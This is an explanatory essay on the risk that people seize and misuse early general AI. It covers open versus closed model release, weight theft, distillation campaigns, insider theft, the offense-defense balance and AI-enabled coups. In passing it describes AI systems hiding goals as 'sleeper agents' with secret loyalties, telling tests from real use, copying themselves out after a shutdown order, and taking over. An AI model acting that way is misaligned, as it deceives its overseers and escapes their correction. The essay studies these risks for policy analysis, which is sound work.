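# The Risk That Bad Actors Seize and Misuse Early General AI

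## What the risk is and where the concern comes from

The capture and misuse of early general AI is the proposed risk that a person, group, company or state gets hold of a general-purpose AI system that someone else built and uses it to do serious harm while people still control the system. It differs from the more widely discussed risk that an AI system escapes human control. Some of the early writing about it came from researchers who wanted to develop AI in the open, since publishing a powerful system also makes it available to people with bad intentions.

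Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a skilled human. A program that only plays chess does not qualify, but a single system that could draft a contract, trace a fault in a program and plan a laboratory experiment might. An early-stage general AI is a powerful tool that cannot yet act effectively against the will of whoever runs it. Some models of 2026 give an idea of what such a tool can do. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic used its Mythos model to find a 27-year-old security hole in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and that Mozilla used a preview of the model to find and patch 271 holes in the Firefox browser. An intruder could use a list of such holes to break into systems where they have not been patched.

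Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, as when a fraudster uses a model to write thousands of personalized letters to pensioners. Loss of control is harm from an AI system that acts against its operators' intentions and that they cannot reliably stop. An example would be a system that copies itself to outside computers after its operators have ordered it to shut down. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, makes the same distinction, classifying misuse as malicious use and loss of control as a kind of malfunction. The two can overlap, since a person might deliberately release a system that nobody can then stop.

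A thief would most want a developer's model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because whoever has them can run the model. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the finished files costs almost nothing. A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private and lets people use it only through a service, as OpenAI does with the models behind ChatGPT. The developer can then monitor requests, block some of them and ban accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4, run it on their own machines and modify it.

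### The argument over open-source AGI

In *Open Source AI* (2008), Hibbard argued for openness partly because he distrusted the people who would build AI. He reasoned that whoever designs a superhuman AI, or controls the money and machines behind it, acts as an agent for all of humanity, whether they like it or not. Agents can become corrupt and serve themselves at the expense of the people they represent, and the high stakes would make the temptation intense. The standard remedy is transparency, which Hibbard thought had to include the AI's design. He also argued that if nobody can prove an AI will stay friendly to humans as it changes, the next best thing is to let as many intelligent people as possible search its design for flaws.

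The bad actor in this argument is mostly an insider. Hibbard warned of a small group that uses AI to take dictatorial control over everyone else. He rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons, where secrecy has arguably served humanity well, because an elite that uses AI selfishly grows stronger, while one that uses its nuclear weapons loses productive capacity and legitimacy.

Hibbard conceded that an open design might help malicious people to build harmful AIs. He answered that benign and competent builders should outcompete them, and that the "good guy" AIs should restrain the others. He expected there to be enough time for this because progress up to human level would be gradual and democratic governments command more technological resources than any other institution. This answer applies to a race to superintelligence. It is much weaker against the misuse of an early-stage system,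 because a group that wants to cripple a hospital network needs only a tool good enough for that one job before the hospital has prepared its defences. Hibbard's evidence was also thin, and he called it anecdotal himself. He had released scientific visualisation software as open source since 1989 without any of the trouble he feared, but such software offers a malicious person very little to abuse.

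In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) gave more attention to the outsider who might misuse AGI. They report that "it is sometimes argued" that a highly advanced AGI going morally wrong on its own may be a smaller risk than a moderately advanced one serving a human with immoral ends. They name nobody who held this view, offer no argument for it and do not adopt it, though the dangers of AGI were already a topic in the field and a survey at the AGI-09 conference had asked researchers about them. They use the view to ask whether a chosen few should develop AGI in a top-secret installation or the world should develop it in public, like the Linux operating system. They had a stake in the answer because they were building OpenCog, an open-source AGI.

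With the public route, they feared that terrorists or other malevolent groups would "fork" an open project, copying its code and developing it separately for their own ends. But they observed that the many existing terrorist groups make little use of the open knowledge already available about very dangerous technologies. They thought the likely reason was that people who join such groups can seldom turn public knowledge into working machinery. They added that nobody could say how far this protection extends.

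They judged the secret installation to be no safer. Outsiders can subvert the leaders of a closed elite group or attack it by force, and members can defect for power or reward, or after an internal quarrel. They wrote that history is "rife" with such cases but described none. They favored openness by intuition, and said that nobody could weigh the two dangers rigorously.

In both papers, an open project gives away designs, concepts and code, which a malevolent group would still have to turn into a working AGI. But today's general models carry most of their ability in their weights. A group that downloads the weights has a working system, because the developer has already done the engineering that Goertzel and Pitt thought terrorists could not do.

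### Degrees of openness

Most developers publish some parts of a model and withhold others. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of access between fully closed and fully open. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argues that the choice between open and closed is a false dichotomy, and that the benefits and risks of a release depend on exactly which components the developer makes public. The table below follows a seven-level scale used by Bengio and colleagues, and its example of a fully open model comes from *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026). In the table, an API is an interface through which other programs can send requests to a model, and fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data.

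| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one application | Midjourney v7 |
| API access to the model | Build the model's answers into other software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API access to fine-tuning | Adapt the model to specific needs through the developer's service | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
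| Open-weight | Download the model and run it on their own computers | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Also study and rerun the training, within the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | The same, for any purpose | OLMo (Ai2) |

People often say "open source" when they mean open-weight. Meta's Llama models, for example, are not open source by the usual standard for software, because Meta withholds the training code and attaches restrictive licence conditions. Releasing the weights is the step that matters most for the risk of capture. A developer that hosts its own model can close a user's account, but nobody can recall copies of the weights once they are released, and a licence that forbids harmful use does not stop people who are willing to break it. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues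 consider a real obstacle for casual malicious users, but anyone who saved a copy can keep using it and pass it on.

Once a model's weights are public, publishing its training data and code adds little for someone who only wants to run the model, but more for someone who wants to build another. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that replicating a model typically requires access to almost all of its components and to the process that produced it.

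### The routes of capture

Downloading a published model is the simplest way to get one. It gives a bad actor the weights, and usually the code to run them, without a break-in. They still need computers, some technical skill and, if they want to adapt the model, suitable data. But the developer has already done the original training, and CSET points out that fine-tuning takes far less computing power. Safeguards give limited protection, since Bengio and colleagues find them much easier to remove from an open-weight model than from a closed one. Many users lack the skill or incentive to remove them, so the concern is about the few who are highly motivated.

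Someone working only from published ideas must rebuild the system, which takes engineers, training data, and computing power, which makes up much of the cost. At present prices, only states and large companies can do this. However, Goertzel and Pitt observed that the same AGI concepts become quicker to implement every decade because hardware and programming tools improve. They meant this as a reason to start early, but it also means that a design that is harmless to publish today may be cheap to build later.

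Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, so that it acquires much of the stronger model's ability. Whoever does this needs access to the stronger model, a model of their own to train, and the skill and computing power to train it. They do not get the original weights or code, but they end up with a set of weights that the original developer does not control. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and the dispute is over distilling someone else's model without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (2026) describes operators who manipulated their exchanges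 with the model to extract its protected reasoning, the record of intermediate work that OpenAI withholds from the final answer, without breaking encryption or compromising a database.

The most sweeping charges are in a joint advisory by the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accuse six companies and say distillation is the core of their strategy. They call DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data gained this way. China calls the accusations unfounded and distillation a common technique, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. The accusers are commercial and political rivals of the accused. The advisory also lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among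 the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, although R1 came out early that year. Later versions of R1 and V3 might explain part of this discrepancy. Because the accused are companies that want better products, their case is evidence that the route works but doesn't show whether anyone has used it to prepare an attack.

These routes can also combine. If the agencies are right, abilities that American companies kept behind a paid service have passed through distillation into R1, whose weights DeepSeek publishes for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the leading open-weight models lag the leading closed ones by less than a year.

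An outsider can steal the weights and code of a model that its developer never meant to release. The thief needs the skill to break in, and then the same computing power as someone who downloads an openly released model. An outsider can also gain access to a model without stealing a copy. Anthropic had limited Mythos to about 40 companies, but Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing Bloomberg, reports that a few members of a private online chat group were using it on the day it was publicly announced. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had earlier obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. The group reportedly carried out no cyberattacks, and Anthropic could still cut off its access because it had no copy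 of the model. David Lindner, a security executive at another firm, concluded that China must already have gained access, but his only reason was that amateurs had done so.

Insiders can steal AI technology without breaking in, and what they can take depends on what their jobs give them access to. In January 2026, according to the US Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for taking thousands of pages of confidential information about Google's AI technology. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) adds that the documents concerned AI chip technology and that he wanted them for a startup in China. To turn the information into a powerful AI system, Ding would still have needed engineers, a great deal of money and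 manufactured chips. A colleague with access to a model's weights could have stolen a finished model.

A state or another armed force that seizes the system gets the weights, the code, the machines that run them and perhaps the staff, under duress. Seizure requires the least technical skill and the most power, because the taker must control the place where the system is. A government might do it with a legal order and no violence. Whether this counts as capture by a bad actor depends on the government's purpose. It does if a faction takes over a laboratory to entrench itself in power, but not if a ministry takes it over to guard it.

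### Small teams that publish nothing

Secrecy protects a small team's model from being downloaded and makes it much harder to rebuild, but does little against the other ways of getting it. Once the team sells access, its customers can distil the model. Attackers may also get in through a supplier, as apparently happened at Anthropic, which has far more to spend on security. Lindner explained that leak by saying that 40 client companies probably meant thousands of people with access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. A small team is safer in this respect because few people share its secret, but each of them is likely to know all of it. A team of ten can rarely pay for a security department or vet its contractors, and it cannot hold out against a state.

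A small team may not have a system worth capturing. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most small teams will build on open-weight models that a bad actor could download directly. The worry applies to a team with rich backers and careless habits, or to one that discovers a much cheaper method. In the second case, the method itself is worth stealing. A defector could explain it in an afternoon, and the bad actor could then build another system at similarly low cost.

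The team might also fail to notice that it had built something it needed to guard. Goertzel and Pitt doubt that anyone could draw a rigorous line between a narrow AI program and an early step towards a general one. They mention a workshop at which a dozen AGI experts tried to devise tests for progress towards human-level AI and reached no definitive conclusion.

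## Theoretical arguments on whether openness helps attackers or defenders

Hibbard, and later Goertzel and Pitt, mostly compared open projects as a whole with closed ones. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom separately considered openness about source code, scientific findings, data, safety methods, capabilities and goals. He also distinguished the short-term effects of openness from its effects around the arrival of human-level or superintelligent AI.

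In the short term he favoured almost every kind of openness. Software and knowledge of algorithms cost next to nothing to copy, so releasing them lets more people use existing techniques immediately. The effect on later research is less certain, because firms that cannot profit from their discoveries may invest less in making them. He expected faster progress to do more good than harm over this period, noting that automated vehicles might save many of the 1.2 million people who die on the roads each year. He knew that AI might also help terrorists, hackers and repressive governments. But a developer can rarely hold back only the harmful applications, because basic AI research produces methods with many uses.

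Over the long term his assessment depends much more on what the developer opens.

| What a developer opens | Long-term benefit | Long-term cost |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Makes it harder for one small group to monopolise advanced AI, and lets outsiders work on safety | Tightens the race between developers and puts near-leading AI in more hands |
| Data | Much the same as for science and code, though many data sets suit only one application | Much the same, with an added risk to users' privacy |
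| Safety methods | Lets every developer use them and outsiders improve them | Little, unless they also reveal how to build more capable systems |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Helps governments and the public to prepare | May intensify the race |
| Goals and governance | Builds trust and favours projects whose goals many people share | Little |

Bostrom's main worry about openness was that it would make the race to develop AI closer. Laboratories with the same algorithms differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them stay near the front. Suppose that making a system safe takes six months of extra work after the rest of it is finished. A developer with a two-year lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one whose rivals are weeks behind will lose the lead, perhaps to someone less careful. A developer with close rivals could also lose the lead by adopting a safety measure that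 makes its system run a hundred times slower. This argument concerns loss of control, but a close race would also leave less time for vetting staff and securing model weights.

His argument about offence and defence applies more directly to misuse. He imagines that biotechnology advances until anyone can cheaply engineer a microorganism that devastates the natural environment, while protection against it remains prohibitively expensive. Someone would then probably release it eventually, by accident, in a war or as part of a blackmail attempt, and this becomes more likely as more independent groups gain the technology. He adds that the same could happen with cyberwarfare or drone weapons.

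Openness also affects who is likely to build advanced AI first. Bostrom illustrates this with a model that he calls too simple to be realistic. In it, building the AI takes several key ideas, and every researcher has the same chance of finding each one. Suppose five ideas are missing and a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each in time. A team of ten then has a 65% chance of finding each, which makes it nearly 12,000 times as likely as the lone researcher to find all five. If four of the ideas are already public, the team is only 6.5 times as likely to succeed. Publication therefore helps small groups a great deal when they lack ideas, but when they lack computing power, open code leaves the advantage with the states and companies that can pay for it.

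Bostrom used "openness" to mean publishing source code and research. Published weights also spare small groups the cost of training, so computing power now limits them less than it does in his analysis. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) had already distinguished publications that describe a system from those that let people run it. She thought that papers and data were fairly safe to share because it is hard to reconstruct a working system from them, but that releasing all the code needed to run an AGI would be extremely unsafe. As a compromise, a developer could publish the code that defines the system's objective and withhold the code that pursues it.

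A developer might also start open and close later. Bostrom pointed out that findings made long before advanced AI arrives will have spread widely by then anyway, so publishing them early may do little to make the final race closer. But a developer that can stop publishing at any time has not credibly promised to share advanced AI with everyone, and that promise was one of the main reasons to favour openness.

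### When defenders can catch up

Publication gives attackers and defenders the same knowledge, but one side may be better able to use it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019), Shevlane and Dafoe describe the factors that determine which side gains more. How much attackers gain depends on whether they would have found the knowledge anyway and whether they have the skill to apply it. Those who gain most are therefore able to use a discovery but not to make it themselves. How much defenders gain also depends on whether an effective defence exists, whether anyone will put resources into finding it, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it.

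Software flaws often meet these conditions. A researcher who finds a flaw in a browser usually tells the company that makes it before publishing. The company then sends users a patch, often within weeks. By the time most attackers read about the flaw, many of the machines they might have attacked already have the patch. The patch also stops any attackers who already knew about the flaw from using it on those machines.

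Biology is much less favourable to defenders. A capable attacker can immediately use a paper showing how to make a virus spread more easily. Defenders may need years to develop a vaccine, if one is possible, and then must manufacture it and persuade people to take it.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers took their ideas about disclosure from computer security, where disclosure often favours defence, and that nobody should assume the same of AI research. Many misuses of AI, such as scams that use cloned voices to deceive elderly bank customers, exploit people and institutions, which are harder to fix than code.

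Even in computing, defenders cannot always fix a flaw they know about. Mozilla could patch the flaws that Mythos found in Firefox because it maintains the browser and can update it on users' machines. But a hospital scanner with a known flaw stays vulnerable if its manufacturer no longer issues updates. Similarly, the developer of a published model cannot patch the copies people already have.

### Marginal risk

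Much of what a model can tell an attacker is already in libraries and on the internet. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, the risk a release adds to that from existing tools and information. The paper's 25 authors include employees of Meta and Hugging Face, which both had an interest in open models. The framework has six steps, shown here with one of the paper's own examples, using AI to find software flaws automatically.

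1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here, attackers ranging from lone hackers to states use a model to search for flaws they can exploit.
2. Establish how much risk there is without open models. Attackers have long had automated tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks. An attacker needs to find only one flaw, while the defender must deal with all of them.
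3. Establish what defences exist. Defenders can run the same tools on their own software, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw doesn't expose everything.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious users who had automated the search with an open model. They also compared open models with closed ones, whose developers can monitor requests but struggle to tell an attacker's search from a security engineer's.
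5. Consider how easily defenders could deal with the added risk. They can use the same models to check their own software, and they have better access to it than an attacker does.
6. State the assumptions. The analysis assumes that defenders will keep having better tools and will invest in using them, and that more capable models will not drastically shift the balance towards attackers.

They concluded that the marginal risk from this use was low. They found the risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models could be adapted to a particular victim, ran on an ordinary laptop or phone, and had already caused documented harm.

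The conclusion about software flaws reflects conditions in February 2024. Models now find flaws that people had missed for decades, so the assumptions in step six matter much more. Anthropic gave defenders a head start by limiting access to Mythos, but that head start may last less than a year if open-weight models catch up as quickly as the *International AI Safety Report* estimates.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. They said this did not make the studies wrong, but meant that the studies could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk. An incomplete study also does not show that the risk is small.

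Judging each release only by the risk it adds can let total risk build up unnoticed. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns of this "boiling frog" scenario, in which many small increases add up to a risk that nobody would have accepted at the start. Ten releases that each raise the risk by 5% over the one before would leave it 63% higher. Each release also becomes part of what is "already available" when someone assesses the next. The report proposes setting a tolerable level of total risk first and measuring every release against it.

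A comparison on the day of release can also miss what happens after users adapt the model or connect it to new tools. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says such a comparison does not show how much harm a release could later cause. It adds that testing before release has become harder because leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledged that their framework doesn't weigh the risks of a release against its benefits and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

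### Many developers deciding separately

Even if every developer assesses its own model carefully, one may get it wrong. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies situations in which any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone. It shows that if each acts on their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best, even when all of them want only the common good.

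Suppose ten developers each have a model that is too dangerous to publish, and each has an independent 5% chance of misjudging this and publishing anyway. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 40%. With twenty developers, it is about 64%. To bring the joint risk for ten developers down to 5%, each would have to cut its chance of error to about 0.5%.

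The developer who publishes is likely to be the one who most underestimated the danger. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

The 40% figure holds only if the developers' errors are independent. If all ten rely on the same safety test, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the joint risk falls back towards 5%. But a single reckless developer with a 50% chance of publishing would raise the joint risk to at least 50% whatever the others did, so a bad actor may only have to wait for that developer to publish a dangerous model.

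As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone than their own judgement suggests. But a group that waits for agreement will also hold back useful things. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly support the principle. The case for conformity is stronger for model weights than for most decisions, because a developer that waits can still publish the weights later but cannot take them back once they are published.

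*AGI in a vulnerable world* (Bergal, 2020) describes a scenario in which a very large number of people can build dangerous AGI before anyone can build a safe one. Bergal thought this particularly likely if safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI, and if progress depends more on software than on computing power. It would also become more likely if the computing power available to individuals grew quickly, or if organisations could not keep their software secret for long, for example because their security was poor or someone extorted the secrets from their researchers. In a related scenario, a careful group builds safe AGI first but can't protect the world from the unsafe systems that follow.

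Bergal presented this scenario as an intuition, based on seeing small teams with far fewer resources soon reproduce large organisations' results, and asked readers whether it deserved to be taken seriously. For now, the scenario is less likely because few groups can afford to develop a leading model, but a bad actor who can download or distil a powerful model doesn't need to develop one from scratch.

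### The case for openness

These arguments favour closed systems only if those systems stay in safe hands. When one organisation has the only powerful AI, whoever captures it gains an ability nobody else can match. If many others have comparable systems, the captor gains much less and the others can resist. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI in 2015. In an interview that Bostrom quotes, he said the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Bostrom accepts that openness makes a small group less likely to monopolise AI.

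Openness also lets more outside researchers study a model's weights directly, and some of their work needs a model without the filters that closed services impose. Bostrom suspects that developers deceive themselves more easily about safety than about capability, since they get much more objective feedback on whether a system works than on whether it is safe. Outside reviewers would correct some of this self-deception. Kapoor and colleagues note that some studies need more than the weights. For example, researchers need the training data to check whether a model has already seen the answers to a test.

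Defenders benefit from having their own copies of a model. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines to look for weaknesses in its network without sending confidential records to another company. Kapoor and colleagues add that when many products depend on the same model, one flaw can affect all of them, as happened with the Meltdown and Spectre flaws in widely used computer chips. Using a wider variety of models would limit the damage. Bostrom is less sure that openness produces variety, because developers who share code may build very similar systems with the same faults.

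A balance of power works best against attacks that others can see coming or stop. It would help against a faction using AI to take over a country, because the faction's opponents would have AI too. It does much less against someone who releases a pathogen, because other AI systems cannot undo the release.

Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* (2026), tries to keep the benefits of openness while dealing with the forks that he and Pitt feared in 2012. He argues that whether open or closed development is safer depends on seven conditions, which he calls hinges:

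- whether AGI needs huge data centres that governments can find and monitor
- whether people can see what the system is doing
- whether it improves gradually or suddenly
- whether someone can split off a copy and run it alone
- whether a large shared network keeps pulling ahead of such a copy
- whether AI gives more help to attackers or defenders
- whether those in charge are well-meaning and competent

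Goertzel is building a system called Hyperon, which combines neural networks with logical reasoning and is meant to run on many ordinary computers with no central owner. He reasons that if AGI can work this way, nobody can keep it closed, so the only choice left is between kinds of open system. He doesn't defend publishing weights alone, because anyone can download them and train away the safety measures. In his design, much of the system's ability would come from the network as a whole, including a shared model of the world that its members constantly update. Someone who copied the code would not get the network, so the copy would fall behind. Thousands of independent participants would also watch for attacks and respond to them.

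Goertzel is arguing for a design that he is building himself and that has yet to produce AGI. He acknowledges that a rich state might reconstruct the network's advantages elsewhere, and that the wealthiest participants might take over its governance. He also asks what would happen if a system a tenth as intelligent as the network were enough for terrorists to make a biological weapon that killed most of humanity. This last problem is the most serious for early-stage AI, because a bad actor's copy doesn't have to keep up with the network if it is already good enough for one attack. Goertzel answers that secrecy gives no robust protection either, given espionage and reverse engineering, though he allows exceptions for AGI that only a huge data centre can run and for a worldwide surveillance regime. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, he proposes a cryptographic technique for making the network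 harder to fork.

### Whether AI supplies the skill that terrorists lack

Goertzel was more reassuring about terrorists in 2012, when he and Pitt observed that such groups seldom turn dangerous public knowledge into working technology. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, most of them cannot absorb and apply what they read. One reply is that a capable general AI changes this because, unlike a textbook, it can look at the results of a failed experiment, suggest what went wrong, and keep answering questions until the reader understands.

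Some evidence for this reply comes from biology, where much of the necessary skill is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people normally pick up by working in a laboratory. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on such knowledge and on troubleshooting before releasing it in August 2025. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, and the best models came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. Anyone can therefore download a good deal of expert advice. But a test of knowledge does not show that a beginner can follow the advice, or can describe a problem well enough to get the right answer.

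Knowledge may not be the main obstacle to an attack. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that later stages may be better points for intervention, and they cite two studies from 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information for a biological attack. Those studies used much weaker models than today's, but even a group that has the information needs materials, equipment and money, and has to avoid the police. Suppose an attack takes five steps and an unskilled group has a 20% chance of managing each. Its chance of completing all five is about 0.03%. If AI raises the chance to 80% for two of the steps, the overall chance rises to about 0.5%, which is sixteen times as high but still small.

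The old reassurance about openness is weakest for hacking, where the whole attack happens on computers and a capable AI might carry out most of it. But hacking is also where defenders can most often fix the weakness before the next attack. They have no similar fix for a new pathogen, so a small rise in the number of groups able to make one could matter more than a large rise in the number able to break into a company's network.

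## Arguments on whether misuse is as serious as loss of control

Goertzel and Pitt reported the view that a moderately advanced AGI serving an immoral person may be a greater risk than a highly advanced one going wrong on its own. Whether that is true depends on what makes one risk greater than another. Someone who says that misuse is as serious as loss of control could mean any of four things:

- Misuse is at least as likely to cause a catastrophe.
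- The catastrophe would be as large.
- It would come as soon.
- It would be as hard to recover from.

Misuse could be more likely than loss of control, and happen sooner, yet do less lasting harm. Criminals will almost certainly use AI to attack hospitals before any AI system can overpower humanity, but a hospital can restore its records and reopen. Human extinction may be far less likely than such an attack, but it would be permanent.

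Some events involve both misuse and loss of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that AI could cause enough disruption for people to lose control even if no AI gains it. A blackmailer's program that spreads further than he intended and shuts down a country's banks would fit this description, though it began as misuse. Someone deciding how well to guard a model should count such a case as a danger of capture, since it would not have happened if the blackmailer had never got the model.

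### Misuse needs a less capable system

A bad actor needs a system good enough for one job, such as finding a way into a power company's network. An AI system that escaped human control would have to do much more to stay free. It would need to avoid detection, find computers to run on, and keep going while people tried to shut it down. Bengio, in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* (2024), therefore expected that malicious people could use advanced AI for mass destruction even before AGI exists.

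This makes misuse the more urgent problem while AI remains at an early stage, but nobody knows how long that will be. MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, expects human-level AI to lead quickly to AI that far surpasses humans. Bengio reported estimates for this transition ranging from a few months to a few years. If a captured early-stage system had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the risk would be about 0.5% over six months and nearly 10% over ten years.

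### A system that obeys also obeys its captor

Researchers call a system aligned, in a narrow technical sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that alignment reduces the danger of an AI takeover but can make misuse easier. Someone planning a complicated attack needs a system that reliably carries out each step, and a system that pursued its own goals would be of little use to them. The danger from an obedient system depends on who gives it instructions.

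A customer of a closed service can only send it requests, but a thief who has the weights can retrain the system with the same techniques that the designers used to make it safe. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that the developers of one of these techniques, constitutional AI, acknowledged that it makes "pernicious systems" easier to train.

A developer could instead align a system with everyone's interests, so that it refuses to help one person harm another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that this could in principle reduce the danger of takeover without making misuse more likely. But the system would have to keep refusing after being retrained, and they doubt that current techniques can achieve this. Safety researchers also often want a system to be corrigible, meaning that people can change its goals if the first attempt at alignment goes wrong, and anyone who seizes the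 system can take advantage of this too.

A superhuman system determined to resist misuse might succeed. An early-stage system may refuse some requests, but it cannot stop a captor from training the refusals away.

A partially aligned system could pose both risks, because it might be obedient enough to help with one catastrophic attack but not reliable enough to stay under control afterwards. A system that keeps the goals it was first trained to have, even when its operators' wishes change, is less useful for a long plot, but it may also come into conflict with its designers.

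The argument shows that better alignment doesn't remove the risk of misuse, but not that this risk is as large as the risk of losing control. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung define AGI as AI that is better than humans at virtually every kind of intellectual work, which is a much higher standard than matching a skilled human at most of it. They assume such a system could overpower humanity, in which case the people it obeys could use it to do so. An early-stage system gives its captor much less power, and they expect the trade-off between reducing misalignment and reducing misuse to be less severe for current systems.

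Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, also thinks that whether or not an advanced AI goes rogue, the fundamental danger is the power it provides, including easier access to dangerous technologies. He argues that people who find a rogue AI implausible wrongly dismiss the whole risk of extinction.

### Seizing power with AI

A dictatorship supported by AI might never end, unlike a cyberattack or an epidemic. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a country. It focuses on systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking.

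Dictators have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders or go on strike. AI systems could replace many of these people and be loyal only to the ruler. This is most dangerous in the military, where robots and drones might obey whoever controls their software. People plotting a coup might not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could keep other forces from intervening.

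The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might train a system to serve them while it appeared to serve the public, and then have it build the same loyalty into later systems. Researchers have already demonstrated "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar imagine a man called Nathan Reeves who runs a US government project to develop superintelligence. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and has them put a hidden loyalty into the systems the military will use. When the president later tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

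After a coup carried out with AI, strikes and civil disobedience might achieve little because AI systems could do the strikers' work. The new ruler could even replace the supporters who helped with the coup. This is a good reason to think misuse could be as hard to reverse as loss of control. But permanent rule also requires that no foreign power intervenes, that the AI systems stay loyal, and that power passes smoothly when the ruler dies. So the argument is much stronger for a group that leads the world in AI than for one that seizes a single weak state.

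The people best placed to attempt a coup are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Most of them would not have to steal or download the systems they need because they already have access. Publishing a powerful model might even make a coup harder by giving their opponents a similar one. The coup argument therefore supports the claim that misuse is as serious as loss of control, but gives much less support to the claim that open development is the main cause of misuse. An outsider might still carry out a coup by breaking into a poorly protected project. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* suggested that a hacker could impersonate a trusted leader or secretly alter the code used for training.

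### Whether a human takeover would be as bad

Davidson considers AI-enabled coups comparable in importance to AI takeover and much more neglected. In the rough research note *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), he compares what might follow if one person took over the world with what might follow if one AI system did.

Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AI systems only for good behaviour. People who seize power are also likely to be worse than average, and some are sadistic or want revenge. An AI with strange goals might waste the future but would have less reason to torture anyone. Davidson also thinks an AI able to take over the world would be too competent to make some of the disastrous mistakes a human ruler might.

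However, people know much more about human values than about the values of future AI. Most people like friendship, pleasure and games, and a ruler who already has everything may have less reason to mistreat others. If an AI has taken over, its developers' attempts to align it have clearly failed in at least one important way. Davidson also accepts that today's well-mannered models may be a poor guide to future ones, because developers increasingly train AI in automated environments that reward completing tasks rather than kindness. A commenter on the version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* posted to the online forum LessWrong recalled that several people had already considered the question and concluded that a human takeover was probably better in expectation. Neither side has much evidence about how a future human or AI ruler would behave.

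*AI-enabled coups* says that the case for working on human takeover is strong even if it would be only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people work on it. A commenter objected that on this assumption a human takeover might be good news. Suppose that an AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future and has a 20% chance of happening, while a human takeover would destroy a tenth of that value and rule out an AI takeover. A human takeover would then cut the expected loss from 20% to 10%.

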